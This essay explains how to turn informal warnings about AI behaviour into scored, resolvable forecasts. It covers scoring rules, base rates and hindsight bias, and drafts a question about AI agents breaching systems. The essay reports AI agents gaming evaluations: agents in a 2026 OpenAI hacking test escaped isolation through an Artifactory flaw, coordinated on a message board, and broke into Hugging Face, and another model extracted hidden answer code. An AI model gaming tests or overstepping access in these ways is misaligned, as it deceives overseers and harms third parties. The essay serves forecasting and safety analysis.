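# Turning informal warnings about AI behaviour into scored forecasts, and rewarding the early ones

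## What a scored forecast is and what an early warning adds

A scored forecast is a prediction that carries a probability and is graded numerically once the outcome is known. The practice comes from meteorology. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) dates its beginnings to 1884, when John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published three months of tornado predictions and set off a dispute about how to grade them. Forecasters now grade predictions about politics, economics and technology in much the same way. Some now also forecast whether an AI system will do something harmful that nobody asked it to do.

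People who build and test AI systems often warn about how those systems will behave, in sentences like "agents that are pressed to pass a test will break rules to pass it". (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) This is an informal warning, a statement that an AI system is likely to behave in some harmful way, made without a probability, a deadline or a test of whether it came true. Nobody can grade such a warning, though it may well be true and a developer could act on it.

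### What the warning lacks

Four things are missing: a defined event, a deadline, a source that decides, and a probability.

An agent that deletes a failing test has broken a rule on most readings. It is less clear whether an agent has broken one if it finds the answer key in a public folder, or if it writes code that passes the ten listed cases and fails on every other input. Two people can therefore agree with the warning but have different events in mind.

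A forecast's probability can depend heavily on its deadline. In October 2024 the crowd on Metaculus, a website where members of the public put probabilities on questions about the future, gave a 95% chance that an AI system would be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system before 2033. Two months later, 29 forecasters gave 5% on a question with the same wording but a deadline at the start of 2025, about three weeks away (*Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, 2024). That question resolved No. The informal warning "AI systems will break into computers" has no deadline, so it is consistent with both forecasts.

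Someone also has to decide whether the forecast event happened, and a developer, an outside auditor and a newspaper may describe the same incident differently. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. It prefers a question about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050, because anyone can check the answer in a named publication.

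A warning that something "will" happen can imply a probability anywhere from 55% to 99%. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that confident people make claims such as "AIs can never reason" but avoid claims that events can refute, such as "An AI system will never beat a human at Go". He also asks for probabilities, so that people who turn out wrong can see whether they were confidently wrong or only guessing.

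The warning about agents could be rewritten as the question "Will company X's safety report for its next flagship model, published before 1 July 2027, state that the model altered or disabled tests in at least 1% of coding runs whose instructions forbade it?" This is a resolvable question, meaning one about the future that a third party can later answer from stated criteria. These resolution criteria are written rules that specify what counts as yes, which sources will be used to decide, and the deadline. For example, a run might count only if the model changed a file marked read-only. A forecaster who gives a 30% probability of yes has made a forecast that someone can score.

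People use base rates and calibration to choose that number and later to judge it. The base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable cases. Observers recorded tornadoes on 51 of Finley's 2,803 forecasting occasions, a base rate a little under 2%. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten of them should happen. A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful, because someone who had given Finley's base rate on every occasion would have been perfectly calibrated without warning anyone of a tornado.

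### Grading a probability

Grading forecasts by the share that came true works badly for rare events. Finley got 2,708 of his 2,803 predictions right, over 96%, but his critics soon pointed out that he would have reached 98.2% by predicting "no tornado" every time. Yet he clearly had some skill, since 28 of his 100 tornado predictions came true, over 15 times what chance would have given him. Ebert and Milne add that such grading encourages people to predict that nothing will happen, even though missing a severe event is usually far worse than raising a false alarm.

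Predictions about AI have the same problem. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a large set of questions about whether extra training on a given dataset would make a language model misbehave more. The answer was yes in about 22% of their test cases, so a forecaster who always said no would be right about 78% of the time.

A second problem with converting probabilities into a plain yes or no is that 5% and 30% get the same grade if everything under 50% counts as "no". *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes the general point that a rule with one cut-off cannot separate forecasts on the same side of it. Many useful warnings concern events that are still unlikely, and this grading would discard what the forecaster knew about how likely they are.

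Two older rules use the whole probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces them to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. Here p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

A lower Brier score is better. The log score is never above zero, and a score closer to zero is better. Forecasts of 5% and 30% score as follows.

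| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 30% | 0.4900 | 0.0900 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

If one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and another gives it 5%, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.0875 worse if the event doesn't occur and 0.4125 better if it does. The higher forecast has the better expected score whenever the true chance exceeds 17.5%. Under the log score the break-even point is lower, about 14.6%, because that rule penalises low forecasts more heavily when the event occurs, and a forecast of 0% then scores minus infinity.

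Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Plausible rules can lack this property, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that sets the score equal to the probability given to whatever happened. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 17% chance that a fair die will land on six. Under this rule, reporting 17% earns 0.72 on average and reporting 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, reporting 17% averages −0.45, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

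For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. Then the score they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

q(1 − q) does not depend on the reported probability p. (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so any dishonest report worsens the expected score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same two terms, as the uncertainty in the event and the distance between the two probabilities.

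Because of the uncertainty term, a raw Brier score mostly reflects how uncertain the questions were. Even a forecaster who gives the exact probability expects a score of 0.21 when that probability is 30%, but only about 0.02 when it is 2%. On Chen and colleagues' test set, giving every case the base rate of 22% would average about 0.17. Their best forecasting system scored 0.134, which is hard to interpret without that baseline.

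### Being right and adding information

An early warning is a forecast that gives a harmful behaviour a clearly higher probability than the prevailing forecast does, before others come to expect it. The prevailing forecast is the probability that the crowd, market or default model gives at the time.

The crowd forecast in a November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) is an example of a prevailing forecast. The crowd gave a 25% chance that this would happen before 8 April 2027 and a 50% chance that it would happen before 20 November 2028. A forecaster who gave a 60% chance for the period before April 2027 would have been issuing an early warning, but 27% would have been too close to the crowd's forecast to count as one. The crowd had only 16 members, but its forecast was recorded, so a later reader can measure how far an individual forecast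 differed from it.

A forecast can score well without adding information. Suppose the crowd puts the question about unauthorized access before 2033 at 95%. Someone who also says 95% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 if the event happens, but so will the crowd, and anyone who had seen the crowd's figure will have learned nothing new. Going up to 99% would improve the score by only 0.0024. The forecaster who said 30% when the prevailing forecast was 5% gets a much worse score of 0.49 if the event occurs, but improves on the prevailing forecast by 0.4125. On Metaculus, the crowd forecast beats most individuals, so people could get decent scores by copying it. The site therefore hides the crowd's figure for the first stretch of many tournament questions. Other schemes pay forecasters for how far they improve on the prevailing forecast.

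An early warning of 30% is still a forecast that the event will probably not happen. On the question that closed in December 2024, a forecaster at 30% would have scored 0.09, worse than the crowd's 0.0025. That result is weak evidence against the forecaster, because if 30% was the right probability, the event would fail to happen seven times in ten.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Most forecasts about AI concern capability, meaning what a system can do. Carlini's questionnaire does, and so does his example of an AI system passing the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The warning about agents and tests is about behaviour, meaning what a system will do unasked. Early warnings concern questions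 of this kind, such as whether an agent will break into a server when a tester asked it only to finish an exercise. Whether it can break in when told to is a question of capability.

Researchers call such tendencies propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain why they are harder to pin down. With a capability, more is better. The standard model makes the chance of success σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. With a propensity, both too little and too much can do damage, so they multiply two such curves:

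P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the edges of an acceptable band, and A scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15), and a system can miss it by being too reckless or too cautious. The acceptable band also varies by task. An agent that never edits test files behaves well in an exam but can't help a programmer who wants the tests updated. A capability question often needs only one threshold, such as a benchmark score, while a behaviour question also needs a description of the situation.

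The same paper lists problems with current measurements. A single figure for a tendency depends on the mix of situations the testers chose. It also combines tendency with capability, because an agent that never cheats may lack the skill to cheat.

The amount of use matters too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can look safe in a small trial and fail once it handles billions of requests. If a model misbehaves once in a million requests, a test of a thousand has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, but a billion requests will produce about a thousand cases. A forecast that the model will misbehave in testing can therefore be wrong even if the model later misbehaves in use.

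The word "unasked" also needs a definition. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question too vague to resolve as it stands, because nobody has said how to tell a supplied goal from any other. The same difficulty arises with real incidents. After OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, one expert told Scientific American that the result was clearly unintended, while another told Virginia Commonwealth University that its significance depended on whether a model had really acted on its own.

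Written definitions help, but they leave room for disagreement. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed scoring guides for 28 propensities on a seven-level scale. One language model generated test items, each with a target range on that scale, and a second model judged the range from the guide without seeing the target. The judged range matched the target exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%. Some of the mismatch may come from the models rather than the definitions, but a question whose answer depended on a single level would be risky to score.

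Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by defining the event more narrowly. For each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattering or deceiving the user, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with exactly one bad answer. They counted an outcome as yes if the extra training raised the model's rate of bad answers by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless training had shifted it. This definition produced over 5,000 forecasting questions that anyone with the models and data can resolve, but it measures the underlying worry less directly. When they used their forecasting signals to filter a real training dataset, the resulting models gave fewer bad answers on the multiple-choice test, but did little better in an audit of open-ended conversations than models trained on the unfiltered data.

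## Why warnings about AI behaviour stay informal

Most people who warn about AI systems don't define the event they predict as narrowly as Chen and colleagues did, and few give a date or a probability. The reactions to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, are a well-documented example.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit the flaw and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, on isolated virtual computers with no internet access. On 8 July some of them reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages. Between 10 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran code on 41 production server workers at Hugging Face and downloaded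 four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI also gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR (which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities) and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises attempts to look up solutions online more. A forecast that "agents will steal the answers to a test" would therefore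 look right on OpenAI's account but doubtful on the investigators'.

Soon after the disclosure, one participant in an online discussion wrote that the incident had barely moved them because such events were easy to predict in general terms. Another asked to see a prediction made in advance. The first participant admitted they had registered none, but pointed to several precedents. When asked to predict the next public embarrassment, the first participant promised a proper list later, saying that emailing journalists and policymakers about this one was a better use of their time.

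### What people had said beforehand

Both participants credited Seth Herd with a prediction. His late-2025 post, *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter*, describes a near future full of AI agents that are useful but often badly wrong. In that future, Herd wrote, "Alarming, apparently misaligned goals like hacking, stealing, and manipulation are sometimes chosen." He added that these would be sensible ways to achieve users' goals if the agents were competent enough to get away with it.

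That is close to what happened in July, and Herd deserves credit for describing the mechanism. But he didn't forecast the event, because he named no incident or deadline and gave no probability. He also expected the scenario to be "wrong in many ways". The agents in his scenario were clumsy products in everyday use, whereas the July agents were skilled and mostly ran on a model the public had never heard of. One reader replied to Herd that by the time stumbling agents were common, the restricted models inside the laboratories would probably be dangerous, which fits July better.

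In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters*, Chan called the break-in "not a surprise" and credited older warnings. One was by Ajeya Cotra, who later became one of the three investigators. She wrote in July 2022 that models might seek reward through "operational and computer security vulnerabilities". Chan also cited a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote that a model able to run its own code could probably break out of its container. That claim is about capability and has no date. Chan traced similar predictions by Yudkowsky back to 2001, so a reader who took the 2001 warning as a forecast would have waited 25 years for it to come true.

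In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra explained why a system trained to score well might break rules when that raises its score, but she gave no probability of a break-in by 2026. Her dates and odds were for other events. She thought AI powerful enough to transform science and the economy could plausibly arrive within 15 to 30 years. She also argued that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies race ahead, the current style of training keeps working at larger scale, and companies take only basic precautions. This is a conditional forecast, meaning the probability applies only if those assumptions hold. She called her illustrative story "very unlikely" to happen in its exact form.

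The closest statement in time came from METR (2026), which reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 12 days before the agents got out. METR had detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR had seen the same tendency that the agents later showed, but it didn't turn this into a forecast. It called the detection of such overt misbehaviour "a reassuring sign", because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. The July attack doesn't directly refute that judgement, because the judgement concerned catastrophic misalignment rather than break-ins and Sol was not the main model behind the attack.

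There was enough material for a rough base rate. Chan mentions a METR review from May 2026 that listed 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, including an attempt by an OpenAI model to hack METR's infrastructure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which a model accidentally given an impossible task tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure. But in the system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the models' safety tests, OpenAI rated them below its highest level of cyber capability. A forecaster in early July would have had to weigh the incidents against that rating, and nobody in the discussion could name one who had.

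### The hours a forecast takes

It takes a minute to say that agents cheat on tests. Turning that remark into a forecasting question means choosing a model, a test and a deadline, then deciding what counts as cheating and who will check. The rules on cheating can change the result a great deal. In its report, METR tried to estimate the length of task that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

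The forecaster then has to estimate a probability, which may take further research. In a 2021 exchange about how abruptly AI would transform the world, the researcher Paul Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on almost anything. Each thought the other should write out his expectations first. Yudkowsky said he was trying to write down how he expected the next five years to go, but long pieces took stamina and he had been tired. He had earlier compared the task to correcting popular errors about economics, where he could put time and energy into stating what seemed obvious to him and get credit later.

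Yudkowsky called such work a public service. Part of the difficulty is that anyone can use a published forecast, but its author does all the work of writing it. Some schemes try to make up for this by paying forecasters for their hours. Without pay, people already busy with research or campaigning have little reason to start. Even Christiano, who offered to bet, doubted that betting was a good use of time.

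### A vague warning risks less

Carlini complained that confident people avoid claims that events could refute. They may not be doing this deliberately. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't be especially surprised" if machine translation suddenly jumped into new uses. Christiano replied that he did not know what the phrase meant, and that they would need much more detail to find a disagreement.

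The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, calls this sort of language "vague verbiage". In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner give an example from 1951, when CIA analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

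A simple calculation shows why a cautious person might prefer such sentences. Suppose that a correct public prediction earns 1 unit of reputation and a failed one costs L units. Suppose too that readers treat any prediction as failed if the event doesn't happen, even when the forecaster said 30%. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then expects

p − (1 − p)L

from publishing. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a miss costs twice as much as a hit earns, the forecaster should keep quiet about anything less likely than 67%. At 30% the expected result is a loss of 1.1 units.

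An undated warning about the same danger has no deadline by which it can be proved wrong. If its author earns only half as much credit when something similar happens, and the chance of that is also 30%, the author expects to gain 0.15 units. The value of L is a guess and will differ between people. But the early warnings that would be most useful often have probabilities well below one half, and this arrangement discourages those forecasts most. A proper scoring rule treats a 30% forecast fairly over many questions, but a reader who remembers one failed prediction isn't judging the forecaster that way.

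The credit after July followed this pattern. Chan credited sentences from 2022 and from a popular book, and people online credited a scenario whose author had expected it to be partly wrong. None of the writers they credited could have lost anything if July had passed without incident. Sceptical claims often have the opposite problem. Someone who says that AI agents will not replace large numbers of skilled workers can be proved wrong within a year, but each year without such replacement adds only a little support for the claim.

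Vivid statements also spread faster. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by the next afternoon the alarm in Washington had spread to both parties, although the Hugging Face break-in had already unsettled politicians there. Anthropic's head of alignment science responded with something closer to a forecast, putting the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at over 10%. That statement has an event, a deadline and a rough probability, but nobody would be alive to score it if the event happened. A smaller forecast that somebody could check, such as one about cheating in next year's safety tests, would probably get less coverage.

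### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). His participants read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred.

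Participants who didn't know the ending gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it about 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from about 21% to 38% among people who believed the Gurkhas had won, so the effect didn't depend on the story being true. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still gave inflated figures, and mostly didn't notice that the knowledge had affected them.

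Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the probabilities of possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they tried to recall those numbers. For events they believed had happened, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given.

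These experiments are a reason to give little weight to claims of foresight when nobody wrote the prediction down beforehand. They don't prove that anyone exaggerated after the Hugging Face break-in. The participant who found it easy to predict admitted that this was easy to say in retrospect, and the precedents were real. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published an article on the recent incidents called *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. It supports the title with exercises from 2025, which found that monitoring lagged behind what models could do, and with a scale of warning levels. The exercises and the scale show that the institute took the danger seriously before most people did, but they don't give a probability that such incidents would happen by August 2026.

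A forecast from November 2025 is better evidence of what people expected. A small group of Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of an AI gaining unauthorized access to a computer system before April 2027. Whether or not the July events would meet that question's criteria, those forecasters did not consider a break-in inevitable.

Hindsight bias also distorts judgements about the people who had to decide. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its research network. Its responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. That advice looks careless after the break-in, and OpenAI accepts that,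 "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. If the staff had also recorded a probability that agents would reach another company's systems by the end of July, OpenAI could now tell whether they overlooked the danger or judged it unlikely.

The bias also reduces the reward for forecasting. Suppose someone had publicly given such a break-in a 40% chance while others gave it 5%. Once it had happened, many readers would feel they had expected it too, and the forecaster would get too little credit for having given it a much higher chance than others did.

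### Slow feedback and confidential evidence

Finley could check 2,803 tornado predictions within three months. Forecasters of AI behaviour usually wait much longer and learn from far fewer cases. Cotra's forecasts extended decades ahead. Carlini offered to remind people of their answers to his questionnaire every January from 2026 to 2030. With such slow feedback, someone who habitually says 40% when 10% would be right can keep doing so for years.

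Even when an event happens quickly, outsiders may not hear of it. By 26 May agents at OpenAI had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around the same time, but OpenAI didn't describe these events publicly until August. A forecast in early May that OpenAI's agents would escape their isolation before the end of June would have come true within weeks, yet anyone scoring it on 30 June from public information would have marked it wrong.

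The people with the best evidence are often the least free to use it. As Axios points out, staff at the large AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. Some OpenAI staff could have known that agents had already used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, although OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. An employee who knew this would have had good reason to put the chance of a break-in above the public's estimate. But if a known member of the testing team publishes 40% when everyone else says 5%, readers will infer that the team has seen evidence that isn't public.

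Outside evaluators work under similar limits. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

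The pressure in the later investigation was less formal. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. An evaluator who published a high probability of misconduct at a named company would have the same worry before anything had gone wrong, and with less evidence. Companies could reduce that worry by agreeing in advance that evaluators may publish probabilities even when they can't publish the reasons.

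### The case for leaving a warning informal

The participant who found the break-in easy to predict had a defensible point, because it can be reasonable to expect some event of a given kind even when each specific event is unlikely. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI argued that cyber tests had given good reason to expect models capable of such an attack, but that "the exact details of the incident would have been hard to predict". Suppose an agent could cause a public incident this year in 50 different ways, each with an independent 2% chance. The chance of at least one incident would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

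This is a good argument against demanding that people name the company and the method, but it doesn't rule out a broader question. The participant could have given a probability that agents from any large AI developer would enter another organisation's systems without permission before the end of 2026. A broad event is harder to define than a narrow one, but closer to what the person believes.

A second defence is that a number looks more precise than the forecaster's judgement is. A researcher may have good grounds for thinking that agents will do something alarming soon, but no way of telling whether the chance is 30% or 40%. It might then seem more honest to say "fairly likely".

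*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether forecasters lose accuracy by using words instead of numbers. The researchers rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics into coarser bins that matched common verbal expressions, including the terms US intelligence analysts are supposed to use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the numbers contained information that the words would have lost. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

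Rounding a probability to a word can erase an early warner's advantage over the crowd, even when it only slightly worsens the warner's own score. US intelligence guidance uses "unlikely" for anything from 20% to 45%. Suppose the crowd gives an event 22%, a forecaster gives it 42%, and the true probability is 42%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is then better than the crowd's by (0.42 − 0.22)², or 0.04. If both say "unlikely", and a reader takes the word to mean 32.5%, the middle of the range, the forecaster's expected score worsens by only about 0.009. But the forecaster loses the whole 0.04 advantage, because the two forecasts are now identical.

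The study's forecasters predicted wars, elections and treaties, which often have comparable past cases, and the tournament gave them regular feedback. Someone predicting how an unreleased model will behave has less to go on, and the second digit of their estimate may well be noise. They can still say 30% and add that anything from 15% to 50% seems reasonable, which is more useful than "fairly likely" and makes the uncertainty explicit.

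The third defence is that press interest in an incident fades, while a list of predictions can be delayed by a month. Emailing journalists first in July was therefore reasonable, provided that the list did follow. But the same excuse applies after every incident, and someone who always uses it will never have a record to show the next journalist who asks for a reason to believe them.

Informal warnings also give a reason for expecting trouble, which a bare probability leaves out. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. A colleague who had warned in June that "agents stuck on impossible tasks will attack the test itself" would have given OpenAI something to do, such as removing those tasks or letting agents give up. From a forecast of 20% alone,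 the company would have known how worried to be but not what to change. The colleague could have supplied both the reason and a forecast by adding a probability and a date to the warning.

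## Writing a question that can be resolved

A colleague who had warned OpenAI in June that stuck agents would attack the test would have needed a question before adding a probability. Writing one takes five steps:

1. State the mechanism behind the hunch.
2. Name an event that the mechanism makes likely and that somebody could observe.
3. Fix the class of systems, the threshold, the deciding source and the deadline.
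4. List the borderline cases and decide how each one counts.
5. Ask a second person to resolve the draft on invented cases.

Suppose someone had followed these steps in late June 2026, starting from the warning "agents that are pressed to pass a test will break rules to pass it".

### From a hunch to an event

Agents might break rules because training rewards them for high scores, so an agent that can't solve a task honestly goes on trying anything else that might raise its score. If so, we can predict more specifically that agents will break more rules on tasks they can't solve than on tasks they can, and that they will often target whatever does the scoring. If agents instead break rules because they misread their instructions, they should do so about as often on easy tasks as on hopeless ones.

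The forecaster then looks for an event that outsiders could learn about. An agent might edit a test file, copy an answer key or break into a server outside the test. By June, METR had already caught agents cheating, so a forecast of more cheating would have surprised few people. A break-in at another organisation is rarer and more harmful, which makes it a better subject for an early warning.

Leaving the agent's motive out of the criteria is safer, even though the mechanism predicts that the agent will break in to improve its score. If the question required that motive, a dispute about it could block the resolution. For example, OpenAI and the outside investigators later gave different accounts of what the July agents were trying to achieve.

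### Systems, threshold, source and deadline

"Agents" could mean the products of a few large companies or any program that someone connects to a language model. Under the broader definition, an agent will almost certainly get into someone's server, so the question needs a list of developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It should also specify whether models count before their public release. One successful entry is a reasonable threshold, but the writer still has to define "entry", which could mean reading private data, running code or merely trying a password.

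In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) published the instructions they give to language models that write forecasting questions. Most of the advice suits human writers too. They insist that the source used to resolve a question must exist by the deadline. A regular publication is fairly safe, but a question that depends on a consultancy publishing a particular figure may never resolve. They also want a start date, a time zone and an answer that a person can check in about ten minutes. Metaculus similarly rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

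Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recommends naming a fallback in case the main source for resolving a question fails. Metaculus asks its moderators to consider whether forecasters would really be predicting what the named source will report rather than what is true. For example, if only OpenAI's announcements can resolve a question, forecasters are partly predicting how candid OpenAI will be.

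FutureSearch, where Bosse and colleagues work, recommends in *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* putting the deadline in the question itself, so that it isn't lost when someone copies the question into a spreadsheet. A question about AI incidents often needs two deadlines, because companies may disclose an event months later, as OpenAI did with its agents' unapproved internet access in May. The writer could require the event to happen by 31 December 2026 and the report to appear by 31 March 2027.

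### Borderline cases and a second reader

These choices produce a draft:

> Will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI state, in a document published between 1 July 2026 and 31 March 2027, that one of its AI agents gained access to another organisation's computer system without that organisation's permission between 1 July and 31 December 2026? All dates are in UTC.

After drafting the question, the writer invents borderline cases and notes the intended answer to each. Someone who hasn't discussed the draft then resolves the question for each case without seeing those answers. Each disagreement points to a missing rule.

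| Invented case | What the second reader might ask | Rule to add |
|---|---|---|
| An agent logs in with a password that someone left in public code | Does a public password amount to permission? | Counts, unless the owner meant the public to use it |
| An agent reads a public web page although its instructions forbid internet use | Whose permission matters? | Doesn't count, because the website's owner allows visitors |
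| A tester types the wrong address and the agent attacks a real company | Did the agent or the tester choose the target? | Doesn't count |
| A company states that its agent "attempted to access" a server | Is an attempt enough? | Only successful access counts |
| A newspaper reports a break-in and the company declines to comment | Does silence count as an admission? | Doesn't count |

The mistyped address is the hardest case. The owner of the server gave no permission, so the draft question would resolve Yes. But the agent only did what the tester asked, and the original warning was about agents that break rules unasked. The writer can settle this case by referring to the mechanism the warning described.

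No set of rules covers every case, and Metaculus advises writers to consider how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened. It helps to set a default, such as resolving the question No if no listed developer has published a qualifying statement by 31 March 2027. Anyone who passes the question on should copy all these rules exactly. FutureSearch calls paraphrased fine print the most common reason a forecast disagrees with a market "for the wrong reason".

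### Three deciding sources

The draft relies on a developer's own admission. The same warning could also lead to a question about any public report or about a rate in a named evaluation:

- Public report: Between 1 July and 31 December 2026 (UTC), will a major news organisation report that an AI system independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system?
- Rate: Will OpenAI publish, between 1 July 2026 and 31 March 2027 (UTC), a result from its ExploitGym hacking test showing that at least 1% of one model's runs gained access to a system outside the test environment?

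The public-report question follows the wording of one on Metaculus. Three words in it leave room to dispute whether the break-in at Hugging Face counts as a Yes, even though it looks like an obvious one.

The background text of the Metaculus question defines "independently" as "without human guidance". It contrasts this with a 2018 attack in which an AI system controlled a network of hijacked computers while a human hacker accessed the data of over 3 million TaskRabbit users. In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". People at OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, and *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) pointed out that they had also turned off the model's guardrails. A sceptic could call that human guidance, and the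 obvious reply is that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The prediction market site Manifold has a question titled *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*. Its criteria for autonomous behaviour allow a broad instruction such as "improve our security" but rule out an order to hack a particular target. The July events would pass that test. They might still not count, because the criteria also require a "deployed" system, and the main model behind the attack was an internal research model under test. A government or international body must also have treated the event as a serious breach. A forecaster who had predicted the July events exactly could therefore still have seen the question resolve No.

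"Unauthorized" clearly applies to Hugging Face, which reported unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials. It applies less clearly to Modal, a cloud computing company. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had corrected its account to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal. One of Modal's customers had an "unsecured, user-hosted public endpoint", which the agents used as a base for the main attack. They didn't have to get past a password, but the customer presumably hadn't meant to let attackers use the server. If the agents had gone no further, two careful people could have resolved the question differently.

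Whether an event counts as "reported" depends on when the resolver reads the reports. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI said that the agents were its own. Until then, readers couldn't rule out that a human attacker had launched the agents and chosen the target. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, which copies a Metaculus question about an AI system that scams someone, is stricter on this point and requires confirmation that the system had no explicit instruction to run a scam. That rule prevents a premature Yes, but it could also exclude real cases in which nobody finds the operator. The Modal correction is a reason for the resolver to use the reports as they stand on a fixed later date, such as 60 days after the deadline.

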